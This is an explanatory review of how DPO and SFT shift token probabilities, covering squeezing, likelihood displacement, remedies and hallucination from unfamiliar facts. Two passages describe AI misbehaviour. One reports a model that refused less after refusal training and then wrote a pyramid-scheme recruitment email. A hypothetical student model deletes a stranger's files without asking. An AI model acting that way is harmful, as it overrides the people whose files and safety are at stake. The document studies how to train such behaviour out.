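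During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose steadily, in one case from −130 to −90. Paraphrases and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. They rose because the model initially learns something they share with the preferred answer, such as ordinary English. As the preferred answer becomes likely, the error signal shrinks and this indirect effect weakens, but training continues to shift probability to the preferred answer from everything else. Shuffled words have little in common with the preferred answer, and their probability fell from the start.

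Preferred answers to *other* training questions behaved differently. The model had never seen them paired with the prompt in question, but their probability after that prompt kept rising. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a cause of some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts that it learned for another. They measured log-probabilities and did not count how often the models actually wrote borrowed answers, so this remains a hypothesis. (Experiments with facts that are new to the model provide more direct evidence on hallucination.)

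They also found that training on one ChatGPT text raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts, even when their meanings were unrelated. They suggest that the idioms a model tends to use may identify its writing.

DPO widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, as intended. But after at most a brief rise, every kind of answer the researchers had prepared lost probability, including the preferred one. At the same learning rate, most of these answers lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT.

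To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland went through the preferred answer position by position, took the most likely next token at each, and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a larger gain than SFT gave to its own target. The total shows how peaked the model's predictions have become. Ren and Sutherland call the result a greedy answer, but it isn't a text the model would write, because each token follows the preferred answer's words instead of the model's own previous choice, and the top token can change between measurements.

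More peaked predictions are a problem if the most likely tokens are bad. These tokens reflect the model's predictions before preference training, and stringing them together can produce loops. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrase after long preference training. They also found that the answers' probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten passes of SFT than after one. This fits the theory, since longer SFT makes predictions more peaked and leaves the rejected answer less likely.

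### Why another model's answers make it worse

In off-policy DPO, the student may find both answers improbable, and the rejected answer is then like token D. In on-policy DPO, the student writes the rejected answer itself, so most of its tokens are like token A. Ren and Sutherland give this difference as one reason on-policy DPO usually works better.

If a model draws the rejected token from its own probabilities, then for a small step the expected change in every token's log-probability is zero. Rejecting likely tokens spreads probability out, and occasionally rejecting an unlikely one concentrates it again. Off-policy data can consist almost entirely of unlikely tokens, so little offsets the concentration.

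Research on reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is also on-policy, mostly agrees. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training a model only to make its wrong answers less likely improved accuracy and preserved the variety of its output. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that entropy stayed higher when training used only wrong answers and dropped quickly when it used only right ones. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) disputes that negative updates counteract concentration, because the freed probability goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely. The table above is compatible with both views. Pushing down A raises the probability of both C and D and increases the entropy from 0.41 to 0.45, but about four fifths of the freed probability goes to B.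 Pushing down D reduces the entropy to 0.21.

Using the model's own answers doesn't fully remove the problem. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that beat the group's average. They sampled eight answers per question from models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the effect of a single update. For some questions, the correct answers barely gained probability or lost it. For most of those questions, the correct answers gained far more when the update ignored the wrong answers. Pushing down wrong answers still helped overall, since training without it lowered average performance in mathematics by 1.3%. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models trained to use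 search tools, identifies wrong answers that the model finds unlikely as especially harmful to correct ones.

Even when the rejected text is what the model would have written, lowering its probability may not make useful text more likely. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget something by lowering the probability of text that contains it. *ReLearn* (2025) did this to a Gemma model that had a single dominant next token, and the probability spread across random tokens. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that much of the probability moved to likely paraphrases of the answer the model was supposed to forget.

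The same could happen to a disposition. Suppose a student model tends to free up disk space by deleting a stranger's files, and a developer wants to train this out of it. The rejected example shows another model deleting the files with an elaborate script that the student would never write. Pushing down the script's tokens raises the probability of the tokens the student was already most likely to produce at those positions, which may well be its own deletion command. A rejected example is probably safer when it closely resembles what the student would do.

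### Making the rejected answer likely first

If pushing down unlikely answers causes the damage, making those answers more likely beforehand might prevent it. Ren and Sutherland tried this by including the rejected answers in SFT alongside the preferred ones, then running DPO as usual. The SFT stage raises the probability of answers that DPO is meant to lower, but DPO can reverse this because it pushes hard on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate.

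They compared the method with ordinary SFT followed by DPO, using Qwen1.5-1.8B and about 1,000 test prompts from Anthropic-HH. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which model had given the better answer. The table shows how often they chose the model that had trained on both answers:

| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
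| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new method was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. With Claude as the judge, the new method won 52% of 1,000 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The probability distribution over the top choices also became less peaked, and the probabilities of the other answers fell more slowly.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the experiment and got a less encouraging result. They also tested a remedy of their own, a gate that weakens the push on a rejected answer once the model finds it unlikely. The gate depends on the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is one divided by its perplexity. At a mean of 0.30 the push keeps practically all its strength, at 0.10 it keeps half, and at 0.05 only 8%. The next table gives the average change in log-probability for Pythia-410M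 on Anthropic-HH, compared with the model before DPO:

| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

SFT on both answers protected unrelated text somewhat but did nothing for the preferred answer. One likely reason is that DPO soon makes the rejected answer improbable again, and the squeezing resumes. The gate works throughout training, and the preferred answer gained probability with it. This is good evidence that the push on unlikely answers causes much of the damage, but the test isn't clean. The gate also slows the growth of the gap in DPO's loss, which keeps the upward push on the preferred answer stronger for longer. The exact figures also call for some caution, because in sensitivity tests on the same model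 with the same training budget, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred answer by only 4.84.

It is less clear whether the gated models write better answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred their answers in 52 to 69% of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The judges were asked which answer was closer in meaning to a reference. In one case GPT-5.4 chose a description of the sea that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

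### Larger models and the limits of the theory

Squeezing can persist in larger models. Mouiche and Bahi found that on Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the preferred answer by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred answer rose by 1.13. Models of the same size can therefore behave quite differently, and the dataset also matters. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply. Its remedy favours weights around which the loss changes little, and it improved DPO on models including Mistral-7B. These models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in frontier models.

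Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only a single prediction, with the network's internal features held fixed and only the last layer updated. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole answers by treating an answer's log-probability as if it were a single logit. In a real language model, answers share tokens and weights, so training can't adjust one answer in isolation.

The three-factor analysis also assumes that similarity is fairly stable, so that the examples that influence each other most early in training still do so later. For the digit network, Ren and Sutherland could compute $\mathcal{K}$ directly. Its size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed roughly the same. For language models this takes too much compute, so they estimated a lower bound on $\mathcal{K}$ from the observed changes in log-probability. The bound was fairly steady in both SFT and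 DPO, which supports the assumption only indirectly.

A bigger gap is that the proof considers only the downward push, whereas DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. When both answers follow the same text, the two pushes partly cancel. Suppose C is the preferred token and D the rejected one at the same position. The terms that would have raised A and B cancel, so C's logit rises by 1 and D's falls by 1. A's probability then falls from 0.90 to 0.875, so no squeezing occurs.

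Once the answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, and the two pushes no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when those contexts are dissimilar, but they leave how the pushes interact to later work. When the contexts remain similar, the preferred answer can instead lose probability because pushing down the rejected answer also pushes down what the two have in common.

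## When preference training lowers the preferred answer

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even while the training loss falls steadily. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They measure it by the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the training data, though the definition also applies to a single pair. The harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, as a paraphrase would be, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

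The loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −40 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −62. The preferred answer is now 148 times less likely, but the gap has widened by 15, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had risen by 15 and the rejected answer's had not changed.

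Whether the preferred answer rises or falls depends on the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights, $g^+$ and $g^-$. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, so for some positive $c$ the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx c\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx c\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

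Subtracting the second line from the first gives $c\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the gap. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever the inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

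Earlier researchers attributed displacement to models that were too small, to interference between many training examples or tokens, or to the round of SFT before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary by training on one prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a statement, such as that important goals sometimes require bad deeds. After a round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any point, to rule out unstable training.

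The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over the runs, and some of the tokens that gained:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Fall in preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
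| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The "other forms" are separate tokens for the same word, such as one in lower case or with a space in front. When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to these harmless variants. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite of the preferred one. Models that skipped the SFT stage also showed displacement, though words with the opposite meaning gained probability in fewer cases.

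These falls are measured from a peak, which makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps of training against "No", then lost most of that gain. After 100 steps it was still 0.18 higher than at the start, so this isn't displacement by the before-and-after definition. "Yes" also rose only temporarily in the runs where "No" was the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one. It had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, and variants of "no" were still well ahead at the end. The experiment shows that probability can move to an opposite answer with only one example, one token and a stable loss, but not that a fully trained model would give that answer.

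### Where the probability goes

This happens because of how the model computes its logits. The matrix that turns the hidden embedding $h$ into logits has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$, which Razin and colleagues call the token's unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle w_v, h\rangle$. DPO raises the logit of the preferred token $y^+$ relative to that of the rejected token $y^-$ partly by moving $h$ in the direction $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

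Suppose that "Yes", "No" and "Never" lie on one axis, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then also the direction from "No" to "Yes". Moving $h$ one unit along it has this effect:

| Token | Position | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.85 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.46 |
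| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.01 |

The loss has improved because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "No" itself has become less likely, and most of the probability it lost has gone to "Yes".

Training also changes the unembeddings themselves, which works in the preferred token's favour. For one prompt and one-token answers, the two effects add up to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx c\left[\langle w_{y^+} - \bar{w},\; w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}\rangle + \left(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\right)\|h\|^2\right]$$

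where $\bar{w}$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The second term can't be negative, so the preferred token loses probability only if the first is negative enough to outweigh it. Razin and colleagues' first theorem identifies two things that push it down. One is a large inner product between the preferred and rejected unembeddings, as with "No" and "Never" above. The other is that likely tokens point in the direction $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$, as "Yes" does.

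In real models, the direction $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$ often has little to do with the preferred word. When "No" is preferred to "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of this difference along the unembedding of "No" has length 0.16, and the perpendicular part has length 3.14. The perpendicular part was also longer for every other pair measured. Since unembeddings encode meaning, a step along $w_{y^+} - w_{y^-}$ can favour words unrelated or opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

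Other training examples can make the preferred answer's probability fall further, most obviously when one prompt's preferred answer is another's rejected answer. Razin and colleagues prove that this can also happen when the examples don't contradict each other, because training that raises the probability of some other word on one prompt also raises it on similar prompts.

### Finding the pairs responsible

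For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter as well. If the model processes two answers in similar ways, pushing one down also pushes down the other. Razin and colleagues turn this into a number they can compute before training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The formula has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with $H^+$ and $H^-$ in place of $g^+$ and $g^-$. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The exact result multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2, and the score replaces all the coefficients with 1. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were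 positive in the models and datasets tested, so this is a rough simplification.

To test it, they scored preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions, and selected five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each group with DPO. In all three models, every increase in score from one group to the next came with more displacement. Preferred answers lost a lot of log-probability in the highest group and gained some in the lowest. Ranking the pairs by how many edits would turn one answer into the other, or by the similarity of their final hidden embeddings alone, did not identify the pairs that caused displacement.

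The score depends on the answers' lengths as well as their similarity, however. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with $n$ preferred and $m$ rejected tokens would score $n(m - n)$, which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real embeddings differ enough to carry information, but over 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so length has a strong influence. One of Gemma-2B's highest-scoring pairs is two tutorials on braiding hair, with 268 tokens in the preferred one and 564 in the rejected one. One of Llama-3-8B's lowest-scoring pairs has a full recipe for crab bisque as the preferred answer and a 16-token non-answer as the rejected one. Razin and colleagues did not include length alone among the measures they compared, so it isn't clear how much of the score's success is due to length. They did use a version that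 divides by the answers' lengths in their next experiment.

### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues next tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often, though both models already refused most of them. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a test of 450 unsafe prompts. The researchers kept 435 and used 85% of those for training. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. If both answers were of the same type, the researchers used a separate reward model to choose the better one.

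Because the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After one pass of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama wrote two nearly identical refusals, each offering help with something else, but after training it wrote the email.

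Refusal was the only aim here, so the drop in refusal rates wasn't the loss of safety that developers often accept in exchange for a more helpful model. The reward model's ranking of refusals didn't cause the drop either, since choosing at random between answers of the same type led to similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

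Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that the rates fell again. They also tried adding an SFT term, which directly raises the preferred answer's log-probability, and training on "gold" pairs, which consisted of other models' answers that people had labelled. The table shows how the preferred answers' average log-probability changed:

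| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall, but rose less than with the 5% |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering stopped the loss of refusals, but the preferred refusals still became much less likely. Their lost probability presumably went to other refusals, since most of the remaining examples paired a refusal with an answer that complied. A developer who monitors only the preferred answer's log-probability would therefore have trouble telling the harmful run from the successful one.

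The filtered set also had only about 18 pairs (5% of about 370), fewer than one full batch of 32, so the models trained on it got much less training than the others. That could explain why their refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose.

### Similar answers or improbable ones?

The models in the refusal experiment generated both answers themselves, so the text was not improbable for them. On-policy pairs like these protect against the squeezing effect but evidently not against displacement, which can occur even with probable text when the two answers in a pair are too similar.

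The gold pairs are weaker evidence about who should write the answers. They came from other models, and training on them caused no displacement, so off-policy text doesn't always cause it. But every gold pair contrasted a refusal with an answer that complied, which most of the on-policy pairs did not, and Razin and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth as high for the gold pairs. Either difference could explain the better result.

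Ren and Sutherland proposed that squeezing causes the preferred answer's probability to fall. Razin and colleagues object that it can't do this in the setting where Ren and Sutherland proved that squeezing occurs. If the hidden embedding is fixed and each answer is a single token, only the term with $\|h\|^2$ remains in the formula above. That term is never negative, so the upward push on the preferred token always makes up for the squeezing. The same thing happened in the four-token example when C was preferred and D was rejected.

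The proof doesn't rule out squeezing in longer answers, where the two pushes may not cancel. The similarity of the paired answers also doesn't easily explain why even unrelated sentences became less likely in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. In the refusal experiment, however, the models shifted away from their original most common response, which is not what one would expect from squeezing.

Both causes fit the condition on the gradients, which is that the preferred answer becomes less likely if $g^-$ is long enough and close enough in direction to $g^+$. Improbable tokens have long gradients, and similar answers have gradients that point the same way. An off-policy pair can have both problems, for example if a stronger model wrote two versions of an argument that the student would never make. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*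 treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon. Distinguishing them seems more useful, because they require different data. Sampling the rejected answer from the student reduces squeezing, but doesn't help when the two answers are nearly the same.

Such pairs are common. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, both answers are the single word "Female". In the other, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred answer adds that Dan is the protagonist. The first pair is harmless because the training updates from two identical answers cancel. With the second pair, DPO trains the model to raise the probability of one answer relative to the other, even though the difference between them hardly matters to the reader.

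### Protecting the preferred answer

Most remedies change the loss rather than the data. One is to add an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$, which gives the preferred answer's log-probability an extra upward push of $\lambda\|g^+\|^2$. A large enough $\lambda$ keeps that log-probability from falling, but the right value varies. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues tried three values and chose 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. If a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, the term also brings back SFT's drawbacks.

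DPO-Positive, a 2024 method, changes the DPO loss only when the preferred answer's log-probability is below its starting value, by giving extra weight to that fall. In the example at the start of this section, the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's by 20. An extra weight of 5 on the preferred answer's fall raises the resulting loss from 0.20 to 1.31. The loss was 0.69 when training began, so lowering both answers by these amounts now increases it.

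In DPO-Shift, Yang and colleagues instead weaken the downward push on the rejected answer by multiplying its term in the loss by a factor $f$ below 1. They prove that one training step then adds an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ to the change DPO would make in the preferred answer's log-probability. This helps only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs in a Llama 3 8B model. However, the model gets worse at telling the answers apart. With smaller values of $f$, the preferred answer gained on the rejected one in fewer test pairs.

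The effect on the quality of answers was modest. Yang and colleagues used MT-Bench, on which GPT-4o graded the models' answers out of ten:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Halving the downward push lost much of DPO's benefit. Values of $f$ closer to 1 did slightly better than DPO for Llama and no better for Qwen, although gradually raising $f$ from 0.95 to 1 during training brought Qwen to 7.04. On data like this, a factor above 1 is too high. With $f = 1.05$, Llama soon wrote unreadable text.

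A fixed factor can't suit every pair, because the balance it needs to correct depends on the gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, worked out what the balance should be. Many preference losses use the same two gradients and differ only in how strongly they push each answer. If $d^+$ is the strength of the upward push and $d^-$ that of the downward push, the preferred answer does not fall and the rejected answer does not rise when

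$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, assumed to be positive. Below this range both answers lose probability, and above it both gain. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and the rejected answer's gradient is three times as long as the preferred answer's. The ratio must then be between 1.5 and 6. DPO always has a ratio of 1, so both answers fall. DPO-Shift has a ratio of $1/f$, so $f = 0.5$ would fix this pair and $f = 0.95$ would not. As the two gradients become more alike, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the range shrinks to a point, so near-duplicates leave almost no room for any loss to raise one answer and lower the other.

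Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the pushes during training to keep their ratio near the middle of the range, which is 3 in this example. It estimates the gradients' lengths from the output layer alone, so it adds little computation. Training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11, though the full training of a much smaller model took 59 minutes instead of 50.

Calibration helped a lot only where training had gone badly wrong. Mistral-7B's average over six benchmarks was 24.3 after ordinary DPO and 36.4 with calibration. Five of the six other losses tested gave between 35.9 and 36.4 without calibration, and adding it changed their scores by at most 0.4. Without calibration, DPO scored 22.7% on one multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would give, so calibration seems to have corrected a training failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised DPO's average from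 44.8 to 45.3. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of whether calibration would have preserved the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall in the preferred answer's probability to a few outlier tokens, whose own probabilities drop so far that they lower the probability of the whole answer. Adding a regularization term to the DPO loss kept the preferred answers about as likely as before. *ACPO* (2026) found that in models that process images as well as text, the preferred answer's probability rose briefly under DPO, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. Putting most of the pressure on the rejected answer kept the preferred answer's probability fairly steady.

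*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty depends on a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. DPO doesn't meet this condition because its function, $t \log t$, has its minimum at about 0.37. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a loss resists displacement, but a loss designed to meet it reduced displacement in practice and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

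Filtering by CHES score has a different drawback in that it discards most of the data. In the refusal experiment, it worked only when at least 85% of the pairs were removed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that difficult pairs, including those that cause displacement, are still worth training on with a suitable method. Its method, which orders the training by difficulty, beat both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term for a Llama-3-8B model trained on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues have not tested whether filtering improves general instruction following.

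### When displacement is harmless

Displacement often does no visible harm. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback test set had a perplexity of 19.0 for the Llama model after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$. The DPO model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench even though it gave these answers much lower probability. Most requests in such datasets have many good answers, so a model can become less likely to give one of them and still answer well. Yang and colleagues found that judges preferred DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1, but the judges were also asked how close each answer was to the reference, which favours a method that keeps reference answers probable.

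In mathematics, only a few answers to a problem are correct, so nearly all the probability that a correct solution loses goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may be responsible.

A disposition, like an answer to an ordinary request, can be expressed in many ways, but the refusal experiment shows that displacement can still do harm. The risk may be greatest for a student that already has most of the disposition. Suppose a student asks before deleting a stranger's files three times out of four on every prompt. About 56% of the pairs it writes will contain two careful answers, and 6% will contain two careless ones. DPO on those pairs teaches the student to prefer one wording over another and may make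 it less careful. The pairs worth keeping are the other 38%, in which one answer asks first and the other deletes without asking.

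## Learning unknown facts at the expense of known ones

A stronger model's answers often contain facts that the student never learned in pretraining. SFT on such answers can make the student get other facts wrong, including facts unrelated to the training data. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) measured this effect in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

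### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The experiment depends on knowing which facts are new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata knowledge base into questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four other questions and answers as examples. With every prompt they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model picks the likeliest token at each step, and 16 answers drawn at random. These 170 answers per question sort the facts into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK:

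| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, so this fact is MaybeKnown. The Unknown category seems reliable, because models fine-tuned on other questions answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

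### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues trained copies of the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown facts, then tested them on questions about other people, places and works. The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown facts from the training set barely changed accuracy.

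After 50 passes, the models had learned every training example. Those trained on Unknown facts did worse than models trained on the same sets without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Fifty passes on known facts alone did little damage, so the length of training doesn't explain the gap by itself.

A linear regression describes the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

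Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). If half the training set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the actual run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. The data points come from successive passes of the same runs, so the high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison of training sets with and without Unknown facts is stronger evidence.

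Average accuracy also understates the damage to what the model knew well, because the model couldn't have answered a third of the test questions in any case. The next table shows what happened when all the training questions came from one category:

| Trained on | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
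| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

A model that had fully learned 6,142 Unknown facts got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. The best training set contained MaybeKnown facts rather than the most familiar ones, and it taught the model to answer similar questions more reliably.

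The harm also extended to types of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. In the regression for these questions, Unknown facts had a coefficient of −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned more generally to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

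### Habit, capacity or interference

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without Unknown facts in training, it stayed near 96%. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by about 21 points in the smallest model.

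Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the damage to known facts. The first, which Gekhman and colleagues had proposed, is that SFT rewards the model for answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer, and this becomes a habit. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage. The second is that the model runs out of capacity and new facts push out old ones, so the number of new facts should matter most. The third is interference, in which the weight changes that store a new fact also disturb facts about similar things, so the damage should depend on how much the new facts resemble the old ones.

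One experiment tested whether the names used in new facts affect how much a model forgets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was taught which countries various invented places are in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were otherwise alike, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With name-like places, accuracy on known facts fell further as the number of new facts grew, and was down 39 points at one million. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, even at one million.

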